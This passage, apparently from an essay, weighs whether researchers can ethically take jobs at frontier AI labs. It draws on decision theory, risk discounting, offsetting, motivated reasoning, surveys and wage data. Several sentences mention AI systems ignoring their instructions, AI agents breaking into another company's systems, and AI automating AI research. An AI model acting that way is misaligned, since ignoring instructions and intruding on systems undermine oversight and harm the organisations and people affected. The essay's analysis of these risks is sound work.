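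Doctors ask each patient for informed consent, and a patient can always refuse. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, doesn't think this works for large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, one objector could stop any project that affected many people, and technological progress would end. But without a veto, some people will bear a risk they haven't agreed to.

He would settle for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood. He sees nothing like this now. He takes polls to suggest that most people, at least in the West, would like AI companies to slow down.

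An election would make researchers more like drivers, who don't ask each pedestrian for permission but do obey speed limits set by elected governments. Still, an American election would leave out about 95% of the people at risk. Children can't vote, and a majority might accept a gamble for people who had good reason to refuse it.

Someone who can't ask the people affected could still try to respect their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers the idea that moral choices should reflect how cautious the affected population is, perhaps with extra weight for its most cautious members. A researcher who enjoys gambling would then have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives. But in Pettigrew's model, a sufficiently cautious person would rather hasten human extinction than risk a long future full of misery.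 Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject the model's assumptions.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some risks are too small to need anybody's permission. Häggström notes that crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He wouldn't object to an AI system that had a one-in-10^30 chance of ending civilisation.

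The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but warns against applying such a limit to each new system separately, because the risks add up over successive releases, as they do for Grace's developer.

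Häggström is less sure about a one-in-a-million risk, or one microdoom. He takes the 8,000 expected deaths very seriously, but he won't call the risk unacceptable on that basis alone, because such calculations face the problem of fanaticism. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you an astronomically large reward if you hand over your wallet.

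Probability discounting avoids this by treating very small probabilities as zero, but its supporters disagree about the threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such a man ordinarily ignores. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his at about one in two quadrillion. The researcher's marginal risk of one in 100 million is 10,000 times smaller than Buffon's threshold and 20 million times larger than Monton's. The researcher could therefore ignore the 80 expected deaths when deciding whether to take the job under Buffon's threshold, but would have to count them under Monton's.

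Even Monton's threshold is of little use if the researcher can divide up the work. Four years at 2,000 hours a year is about 29 million seconds, so each second of work adds a risk of roughly one in three quadrillion, which is below the threshold. A researcher who judged every second separately could ignore the risk from all four years.

The online post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a puzzle by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that has a similar structure. Someone certain to get a reward can trade it for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely, and can then trade again as often as they like. Refusing any of these trades seems timid, but after enough of them the person has almost no chance of getting anything.

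Risks also add up across people. If 100,000 people each ignore a one-in-100-million risk of causing a catastrophe, together they raise the chance of one by about one in a thousand, which amounts to eight million expected deaths. The combined risk is ten times Buffon's threshold, so by his standard the group should take it seriously, even though each person's share is small enough to ignore.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Petra Kosonen argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities still have reason to care about human extinction. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a negligible chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, they will probably succeed. But if every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system makes the difference, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

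One remedy is to apply Buffon's threshold to the combined risk from everyone's choices. Researchers would then have to decide whom to include, as the partial Kantian does. The risk from the staff of one small lab might fall below the threshold while the risk from the whole industry was far above it.

In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen points out that ignoring small probabilities for each person can give a different answer from ignoring them for the population. The chemical that causes about 80 scattered deaths poses a small enough risk to each person for Buffon to ignore, but it is nearly certain to kill somebody, so the risk counts when we consider the whole population. Considering the whole population doesn't change the answer for one researcher's contribution to an AI catastrophe, because the chance that this researcher kills somebody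 is one in 100 million, the same as the chance that they kill everybody.

A better reply is that the catastrophe itself isn't improbable. If the total risk is 10%, the researcher raises it to 10.000001%. The increase is tiny, but no one has proposed a threshold that would treat either number as zero. In Pascal's mugging, there is no good reason to think the reward exists. AI researchers, by contrast, gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, so a researcher who accepts that estimate can't dismiss the danger as imaginary.

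## Believing that the work lowers the risk

A researcher who believes their work makes a catastrophe less likely can accept that the danger is real and still see no conflict between the job and other people's safety. Their marginal risk, δ, is then negative. If δ is minus one in 100 million, the job pays an extra $3 million and saves 80 lives in expectation, so both a selfish and an impartial researcher would take it.

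A small difference in confidence can change the sign of δ. Suppose a researcher's work will change the chance of catastrophe by one microdoom, or 8,000 expected deaths, but they don't know in which direction. Taking the job saves 160 lives in expectation if they are 51% sure that the work will help, but causes 160 deaths in expectation if they are 49% sure. Nobody can judge their own effect on the future of AI that finely, so a researcher who wants the job can easily arrive at 51%.

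The researcher also has to compare the job with the best alternative. Someone who would cut the risk by two microdooms at a non-profit and by one at a frontier lab leaves the risk one microdoom higher by choosing the lab, even though the work there is useful.

### Joining a lab despite the danger

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he published an essay about leaving for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI system, Claude, should behave. He estimated at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and wrote that everyone who chooses to work there should face the company's possible part in that. He doesn't think better medicine and faster growth justify this risk, given what people now know about safety. The only justification he finds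 viable for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

He went to Anthropic because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also tentatively thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation. A frontier company can study the most capable systems, publicise their alarming behaviour and lend weight to calls for regulation. He weighed these benefits against Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race. When he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about the version without it. He warns that this thought experiment can mislead, since without the company its staff would be doing something else, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

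Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on whether the company does good overall. He says that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. Suppose a lab with 1,000 staff adds 1,000 microdooms to the risk, an average of one per employee. A safety researcher who adds one microdoom by helping the lab, but whose findings cut the risk by three, still lowers it by two.

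Carlsmith sees two further problems even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. One is whether morality permits people to join a harmful enterprise at all, which was George the chemist's worry. The other comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Some decision theorists think people should consider what their choice implies about others who reason the same way, as well as what it causes. On this view, if 500 safety-minded researchers all decide by the same reasoning, each is in effect choosing for the whole group and should compare labs that employ all 500 with labs that employ none. Carlsmith doesn't work this out in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, are right to be there. That intuition is weak evidence, because liking and respecting these people could easily produce it.

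Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that July that working at an AI company is not like littering. He agrees that people shouldn't litter, even if one wrapper makes little difference, because the world would be better if everyone who thought like them refrained. But he says too many people in the AI industry don't believe in the risk or don't want to slow down. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects that its rivals would celebrate and find it easier to recruit. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off on balance. Carlsmith gives the decision theorists a similar answer, that people who will race whatever anyone else does are not reasoning the way he is.

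Whether safety-minded staff lower the risk by working at AI labs depends on how rivals would behave. In the racing model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that credibly commits to going more slowly causes its rivals to slow down too. A short delay could also lower the risk considerably. If each extra year for safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, a one-month delay would lower it by about 830 microdooms, or 830 chances in a million. Staff whose work shortened the time available by a month would have to lower the risk by more than that from inside the labs to reduce it overall.

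### Safety research

The case for working at a lab is simplest for someone whose findings other companies can use, because then it doesn't matter much which company is ahead. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he wants Anthropic to find safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. He compares this with campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies gave in quickly, partly because the change cost them little, and he thinks they have kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. The comparison also suggests that companies may ignore an expensive measure, however much safer it would make everybody.

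Carlsmith accepts part of an argument that his own job isn't important. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and writing better instructions would do little to reduce it.

Remmelt Ellen (2024) goes further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, arguing that such work does harm on average. Methods for inspecting and correcting AI systems also make them easier to sell, and research into dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas. In a well-known precedent, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a training method in which people compare an AI system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers thought of it partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

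An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao describes pressure in the same direction in a reply to Vojtěch Kovařík's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Leogao writes that safety projects get a huge boost inside the company if their backers can argue that the work will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in the current product. Leogao thinks this is why so much work called alignment concerns today's model rather than the far more capable systems that people fear.

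Useful safety work can therefore have a positive δ. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, a single day's delay lowers it by about 27 microdooms. A safety technique that helps a company release a dangerous system one day sooner must cut the risk by more than that to produce a net reduction.

Ellen also objects that safety teams make the labs look responsible, which helps them recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that advertises jobs at the labs, replied that working at a lab is the best next step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. One commenter pointed out that the labs then benefit from the charity's own reputation for doing good. This effect is hard to measure, but it is probably larger when a well-known critic of the industry joins a lab than when a new graduate does. Carlsmith says he wrote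 his essay partly so that people wouldn't take his move as a general endorsement.

### Influence from within

Some researchers hope to change what a lab does by persuading their colleagues. A commenter on Ellen's essay thinks this can justify even a job making AI more capable. The commenter reasons that someone else would do the work about as well but with less concern for safety, and that colleagues may take safety concerns more seriously from an engineer than from a member of the safety team, who is expected to raise them.

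Ellen doubts that safety researchers influence the lab rather than the other way around. Managers can move a safety researcher onto a product, and the researcher must comply or risk being fired. Working long hours among equally well-paid colleagues also makes it hard to keep an independent view. According to leogao, people at OpenAI don't really get fired for caring about extinction, apart from one case with complicated circumstances. Instead, they leave because they feel sidelined or unhappy. Someone who expects to influence a lab over ten years should therefore ask how long people with their views usually stay.

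An employee's influence matters most when the safe choice is expensive for the company, which is also when owning shares creates the strongest conflict of interest. An employee with $10 million of equity loses $1 million if a delay they recommend cuts the company's value by a tenth. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now. He told a critic that he wouldn't turn down that much money lightly, partly because he could donate it and partly because he cared about security and helping his family. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to quit or to have his shares fall in value. That would reduce the pressure on him, but a delay that lowered their value would still lose him money.

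### Keeping a careful company in the lead

The most ambitious argument is that somebody will build superintelligence, so it would be best if the most careful company did. On this view, an employee who makes that company's AI more capable lowers the risk, even without doing any safety research. If a company gains customers and recruits by being responsible, its rivals also have to become more responsible to keep up, though Karnofsky thinks a company must be a serious competitor to have this kind of influence.

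One person who replied to Kovařík finds it worrying that people at many different AI companies all believe their own employer's work lowers the risk. If the staff of four equally large labs each think that theirs is the best one to lead, at most a quarter of them are right. More of them could be right about the weaker claim that their lab is better than whichever one would take its place. Staff at the second most careful lab, for example, are right if the third would take its place, but wrong if the first would.

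Someone who joins a careful lab to keep it ahead is also relying on its executives to stay careful in decisions they haven't yet had to make. Ellen points out that DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI team to do more commercial research, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic promised investors a model ten times more capable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day be right to drop out of the race on its own. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial momentum, and he distrusts any hopeful story that requires the company to accept crippling losses.

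### Taking the job and donating the pay

A researcher who fears that their work raises the risk might try to offset the harm by donating to charity. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives a recent estimate of what it costs to save a life. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for those that do a lot of good for each dollar. The foundation estimates that more than $1 billion of this funding has saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly one life for every $10,000. GiveWell's estimate for its current top charities is lower, at $3,500 to $5,500 per life.

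If saving a life costs $10,000, the researcher in the worked example could offset 80 expected deaths for $800,000 and keep $2.2 million. (Anthropic matches donations of shares up to a limit, according to one of its employees.) But donating the whole $3 million would save only 300 lives, enough to offset a marginal risk of up to about one in 27 million. Offsetting 10 microdooms would take $800 million.

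Saving one group of people may not justify endangering another. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (2021), the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask when an action that reduces risk can make an earlier risky one permissible. They illustrate their answer with motor boats that release a toxin into a river. Meg goes boating and runs a machine that extracts the same amount of toxin from the same river, so the people downstream are in no more danger than if she had stayed at home. Greg goes boating on Meg's river but runs his extractor in a different one. He can't easily justify the risk to the people downstream of his boat by pointing out that he has helped people on the other river.

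A researcher who donates to malaria charities is like Greg, because the donation buys medicine for a child in Nigeria but does nothing for a farmer in Peru who now faces a slightly higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. To be like Meg, the researcher would have to pay for something that lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million. If the guess in the post on microdooms is right, and one extra safety researcher averts at least one microdoom, paying for that person would offset the risk from the job a hundred times over. The guess could easily be wrong, in which case the money would not have lowered the risk.

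Money also has to arrive in time. Barry and Cullity calculate that someone who offsets each year's carbon emissions a year late still removes about 99.9% of the expected harm, because the gas would otherwise stay in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. But an AI researcher paid mostly in shares may have to wait years to sell them, and a catastrophe in the meantime would leave nobody for the money to help.

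Not every philosopher thinks the people put at risk have to be the ones who benefit. Orri Stefánsson holds that we have stronger reasons to give to charities like GiveWell's than to offset our emissions, and Brian Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* defends giving priority to doing more good in some cases. But this view needs a limit. If saving lives in one place could make up for any harm elsewhere, an heir who kills a rich uncle for $3 million could make up for the murder by saving 300 strangers. Barry and Cullity object more modestly that a person who could remove a serious risk may not leave it in place and spend the money on other good causes instead.

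Their river example can also be applied to keeping a careful company in the lead. Ned plans to go boating without an extractor. Another man pays him to stay at home, then goes boating himself and releases just as much toxin. The town is no worse off than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the man still acts wrongly, because he gets no credit for preventing someone else's wrong.

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) agrees about the case where no extractor exists. Nobody may go boating in that case, and the man would be using Ned's bad intentions to excuse his own pleasure trip. But suppose the man could spend $100 either to run an extractor or to pay Ned to stay at home. Boating with the extractor is permissible, so Berkey thinks the town has much less to complain about if he pays Ned instead.

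A lab that races to keep a worse lab from winning is like the man who takes Ned's place. Its staff would say that they do less harm than the worse lab would. If the careful boater releases 60 units of toxin where Ned would have released 100, the town is safer. Berkey also notes that a person may do something normally wrong, such as injuring an attacker, to protect the victim of somebody else's wrongdoing. The researcher's $3 million fits this defence badly, because the victim's interest is what justifies the rescuer. The town could also still ask why the careful boater didn't try to get all boats off the river.

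### How interest can bend belief

People may also avoid finding out whether they are doing harm. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Only 26% took the $6. In another version, a coin toss had decided which choice was better for the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. Among those whose taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1, 63% took it.

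*Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the truth, but only 3% did when they had to click to avoid it. AI researchers can't learn δ with a click. Trying to find out would take months and might not produce an answer, so most of their ignorance isn't a choice. But a researcher who never reads a serious argument that the work is dangerous, when a colleague could recommend one in a minute, is much like the participants who didn't click to learn the truth.

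Even people who look at the evidence may read it in their own favour. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students play the two sides in a lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both students read the same case file and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When they knew their side before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

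The bonus gave the students a reason to be accurate, so most of them probably believed what they wrote. A researcher who starts reading about AI risk after joining a lab is like a student who already knows which side to argue. Carlsmith says he feels lucky to have worked out and published many of his main views before he joined Anthropic. That protects him from one kind of bias, but he could still read new evidence differently now that he works there.

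Money may not be the strongest influence on people's judgment. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's essay said that the value of their equity hardly affected their judgment, and that they worried more about the influence of their social circle and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Other readers answered that people don't notice everything that sways them. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which makes his position unusually difficult. He told Wiblin that people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked, and gave this as one reason to join the company.

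### Shared denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how false optimism can spread through an organisation whose members are individually quite sensible. He assumes that people feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future. Someone who hears that a project is heading for disaster can either accept the news and dread what is coming, or explain it away and feel better but act on a mistaken belief.

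Whether realism or denial is more tempting depends on what colleagues do. If everyone else would stop the project on hearing that it could cause a disaster, the news is easy to accept because the disaster won't happen. If everyone else would carry on, anyone who accepts the news has to live with the prospect of a disaster they can't prevent. Denial then becomes more tempting, and each person who gives in to it makes things worse for the rest, a pattern Bénabou calls "mutually assured delusion". The same company could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

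Denial spreads like this only when other people's mistakes hurt the person deciding what to believe, and AI research fits that condition closely. In the worked example, the researcher's own job costs them an expected ten cents, while the whole field's work costs them an expected $1 million if it carries a 10% risk. Accepting the danger means dreading the $1 million loss, but a selfish researcher who wrongly denies it and keeps working adds only ten cents to their own expected loss.

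Bénabou's model also explains why a group might silence people it would earlier have wanted to protect. Everyone can see the value of letting colleagues speak up before any bad news arrives, but once it does, the person who speaks spoils a comforting belief. The model doesn't show that any AI lab is in denial, though. Colleagues may share a belief because they have seen the same good evidence, or they may hardly think about the matter. leogao's description of OpenAI fits the second possibility: leogao believes that the vast majority of staff don't regard extinction as a serious concern and that many don't really take human-level AI seriously either.

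### Who joins and who acts

A lab can end up with overconfident staff even if nobody's beliefs are biased. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and qualified people's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so they are right on average. If only those with estimates below 5% are willing to join, the staff's average estimate is 2.5%. A new employee who treats that average as expert opinion will underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

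Higher pay weakens this effect. If a larger salary attracts everyone whose estimate is below 15%, the staff's average rises to 7.5%. A lab that pays extremely well may therefore employ more worried people than one that pays modestly. Leogao thinks selection is very real at OpenAI, since many people who fear extinction refuse to join and stress often drives out those who care most.

Selection has a more dangerous form when one person or company can act for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would do more harm than good, and that several labs could each release it. They all estimate its value honestly, but with some error. If each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

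1 − 0.84^n

for n labs, provided their errors are independent. That is 58% with five labs and 83% with ten. The most optimistic lab decides for everyone, even if most of the others have judged correctly.

Real labs' errors aren't independent, because their researchers read the same papers and often used to work together, so adding labs matters less than the formula suggests. The curse also concerns founders and executives more than ordinary employees, who can't release anything alone. Still, anyone about to act by themselves should ask why nobody else in the same position has done so. The others may lack the nerve or the money, but they may also have noticed a problem. (The same reasoning works against pessimists when any one party can block a good decision.)

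### Decent people in an irresponsible company

Selection is one of several ways a company might come to do something that nearly all its staff would oppose. Kovařík points out that a company can't lose more than everything, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. In his simplified example, an AI company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. The chance of destroying the world costs the company a tenth of its value on average, and losing the market share costs it about a fifth, so a company that followed its financial interests would risk destroying the world.

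Kovařík suggests several reasons why a company could take a risk to keep its customers even if all its employees would prefer to lose them. It may have hired people who underestimate the danger or who don't like to speak up. It may dismiss anyone who objects, and since a replacement would then do the work, each employee has little reason to object alone. Or recognising the danger may require three separate facts, each known to a different team. Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies that happen to work this way may do better than their competitors. Kovařík claims only that a company can be untrustworthy even if everyone in it is decent, not that these are the main forces at work in real AI companies.

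Leogao agrees about hiring and confirms that colleagues say someone else would do the work if they didn't. Leogao doesn't think OpenAI hides much from its staff, and doubts that secrecy makes many people less worried. In a big company, teams don't talk to one another unless somebody makes an effort. Leogao also thinks many senior people are no longer there for the money. They want to achieve something great or help shape the future, and the ones who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years.

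Another commenter couldn't understand how people who work together every day and see the same evidence could disagree about whether their product might kill everyone. In leogao's view this is normal, because few Amazon employees have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and most people at OpenAI also care about their pay, their colleagues and their families. The commenter's surprise is still reasonable, because the heads of AI labs, unlike the makers of delivery drones, say publicly that their products could cause human extinction. These are one employee's impressions of one company, but they suggest that inattention may explain more than greed does.

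### Biased and possibly right

A belief can be true even if a researcher has reasons for wanting to hold it. A surgeon who earns money by operating may still be right that a patient needs an operation.

Bias makes a researcher's belief that their work lowers the risk less useful as evidence for other people. Suppose half of a lab's researchers lower the risk and the other half raise it. If 95% of those who lower it believe they do, but so do 80% of those who raise it, then learning that a researcher holds this belief increases the chance that it is true only from 50% to 54%. If just 20% of the harmful researchers believed it, the chance would rise to 83%. The belief doesn't count against the researcher in either case.

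Critics of the labs have interests too. A person who gave up $3 million would like to think that the sacrifice made a difference, and people who join a campaign against AI companies are more likely to have thought the risk was high to begin with. Anyone who dismissed people's beliefs because of their motives would have to dismiss both sides.

Claims that outsiders can check are more informative, such as the claim that other companies have copied a lab's safety measures. Researchers can also say in advance what would make them leave, before they get used to the job. Carlsmith did this in one respect, writing that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if working there stopped him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do.

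## What surveys, wages and resignations reveal

When a researcher accepts a job at a frontier lab, other people can see the decision but not the reasons for it. Accepting shows only that the private surplus, b, was worth more to the researcher than the harm to others as they counted it. That harm depends on their altruism weight, θ, and on how much they think their own work adds to the risk, δ. Ignoring the few cents of risk to the researcher personally, they accept if

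θ × δ < b ÷ (N × v)

With the figures in the worked example, including the $3 million surplus, the right-hand side is about four in 100 billion. A researcher can fall below that by caring very little about strangers or by believing that their own work hardly matters. Three invented researchers would all accept the same offer:

| Researcher | Altruism weight, θ | Believed marginal risk, δ | Harm to others as the researcher counts it |
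|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | $800,000 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 in 100 billion | $400,000 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | minus 1 in 100 million | A benefit of $400 million |

Ben cares about strangers 500 times as much as Ana does, but he thinks an almost identical engineer would take his place. Chloe thinks her safety research makes a catastrophe less likely, so she would take the lab job even if it paid much less than her next best job.

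Watching more of their choices could be misleading. If the lab cut the surplus to $600,000, Ana would refuse and Ben would still accept, so an observer might conclude that Ana cares more about other people. If they instead learned that their work was ten times as dangerous as they had thought, Ana would count the harm as $8 million and Ben as $4 million. Both would refuse the $3 million, so their choices wouldn't distinguish them. To learn anyone's θ from a job choice, an observer needs to know separately what that person believes about δ.

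### What researchers say about the risk

In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' survey, and 68% of them thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher can therefore take the danger seriously and keep working because they expect the benefits to be larger, rather than because they don't care about the people at risk.

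AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It had emailed 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio, and 2,052 replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

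Those percentages describe only the people who answered. The combined question had 1,489 answers, so in principle the share of everyone invited who would say at least 10% could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the people who didn't answer could easily differ from those who did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method by noting that 15% of those invited responded in 2023, compared with 4% in a larger survey by another team. The response rate fell to about 10% in the newer round.

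It's unclear whether the missing answers would raise or lower the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But people who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5% before it began, three times the average among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but self-selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the question was slightly different and was asked more than two years later.

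The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who replies. In the newer AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098, according to Portfolio. The two questions sound almost the same, yet the answers are 56 years apart. Researchers whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

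AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before AI agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, so researchers may be more worried now.

AI Impacts asked about the danger from AI as a whole, which is the larger difficulty in using the answers to judge anyone's job choice. A researcher who answers 10% might think that their own work adds 10 microdooms, adds nothing or makes everyone safer. The answer alone therefore doesn't show whether they resemble Ana, Ben or Chloe.

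### Asking people inside the labs

Interviewers can ask about reasons as well as probabilities, and can seek out the frontier lab staff whom AI Impacts largely misses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, and four others had previously.

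Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since only five didn't, at least two of the seven current lab researchers must have, and possibly all seven did. Believing that the field is heading towards a severe danger is evidently compatible with working at its centre. (The participants most often worried about a few people gaining too much power and about rapid progress behind closed doors, so their answers aren't estimates of extinction risk.)

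The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI capabilities than the lab researchers. This is some evidence against the idea that lab staff stay because they expect little from the technology. But people who believe AI will soon be extremely powerful are more likely to want a frontier lab job, and working there may strengthen that belief.

Field and his co-authors invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and several more because they had published on the subject. The study is useful for learning which arguments researchers make, but it doesn't reliably show how common those arguments are.

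A series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon's warning, comes closer to asking about δ. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. If he means that literally, he resembles Chloe, and his salary is no evidence of how much he values other people's welfare.

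Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Palisade says that the sample isn't representative. It approached people it knew, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are heavily overrepresented. Someone who trains larger models for the money has little reason to give such an interview.

### Pay for work that people think is wrong

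Wages might reveal views that people won't share on camera. If many workers dislike doing harm, employers should have to pay extra for harmful work. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential, and the usual examples are dirty jobs, dangerous jobs and night work.

In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that jobs people regard as immoral pay more on average. Labour-market records alone can't show why, because those jobs may also demand rarer skills or longer hours. So they also ran a laboratory experiment, in which immoral work again paid more. The participants who least minded acting immorally were the most likely to end up doing the immoral work.

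In *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2021), Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu report that workers in Sweden earn about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. The gap is larger for highly skilled workers, who can better afford to accept lower pay for the sake of sustainability. But polluting industries may also pay more because they are more profitable and share some of the profit with their staff.

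An AI researcher earning $1 million a year who gave up 9% of their pay to avoid a frontier lab would lose $360,000 over four years. If they thought the lab job would cause 80 expected deaths, this sacrifice would imply a θ of at least 0.00045. Refusing a $3 million surplus would require a θ about eight times as high. Accepting somewhat lower pay for cleaner work therefore doesn't show that someone would turn down $3 million more.

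A wage premium also reveals less about the people who receive it than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a job. Of these, 150 don't mind the work, and the other 850 object to it so strongly that they would each want an extra $500,000 a year to do it. If labs have 100 posts, they can fill them all from the 150 and pay no premium, even though 85% of qualified people object strongly. If they have 200 posts, they have to hire at least 50 of the 850 and pay them the extra $500,000. Assuming everyone in the same job gets the same pay, the people who don't mind the work receive it too.

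In the first case, people who don't mind the work take it, and the premium is zero. In the second, the premium also compensates some employees for discomfort, but up to three-quarters of the pay rises go to people who feel none. An economist who saw the $500,000 premium and assumed that everyone needed it to overcome moral objections would be wrong about up to 150 of the 200 employees.

Frontier labs also pay well because they compete for scarce talent, so high pay alone can't show that researchers find the work troubling. Stern's method, which compares several job offers made to the same biologist, would work better. Researchers with offers from both a frontier lab and a university could report how much more the lab would have to pay them to choose it, and how much of that difference was for moral discomfort rather than secrecy or longer hours.

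Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed American AI professionals for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American Machine?"*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most respondents were positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, and they were more willing if the project was humanitarian. This suggests that many of them cared about what their work would be used for, though they didn't have to turn down a salary to say so.

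### Jacob Coxon's two months

Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly planning to list on the stock market as early as October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The shares he gave up might therefore soon have become easy to sell.

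The timing of Coxon's departure is more informative than the departure itself. Someone who dislikes a job and plans to leave will normally wait two months if a large payment is due. Suppose the payment was $500,000 (an invented figure) and Coxon thought his work added to the risk at the rate in the worked example, 80 expected deaths over four years. Two more months would then cause about 3.3 expected deaths, counted as a loss of $33 million. Giving up $500,000 to prevent that implies a θ of at least 0.015, four times the weight needed to refuse the job in the worked example.

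That estimate depends on whether two more months at Anthropic would have done harm, and they might not have. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage where a model acquires most of its abilities. But according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. If he thought two months of safety research would do no harm, then under the altruism formula he had no reason to leave before the shares vested.

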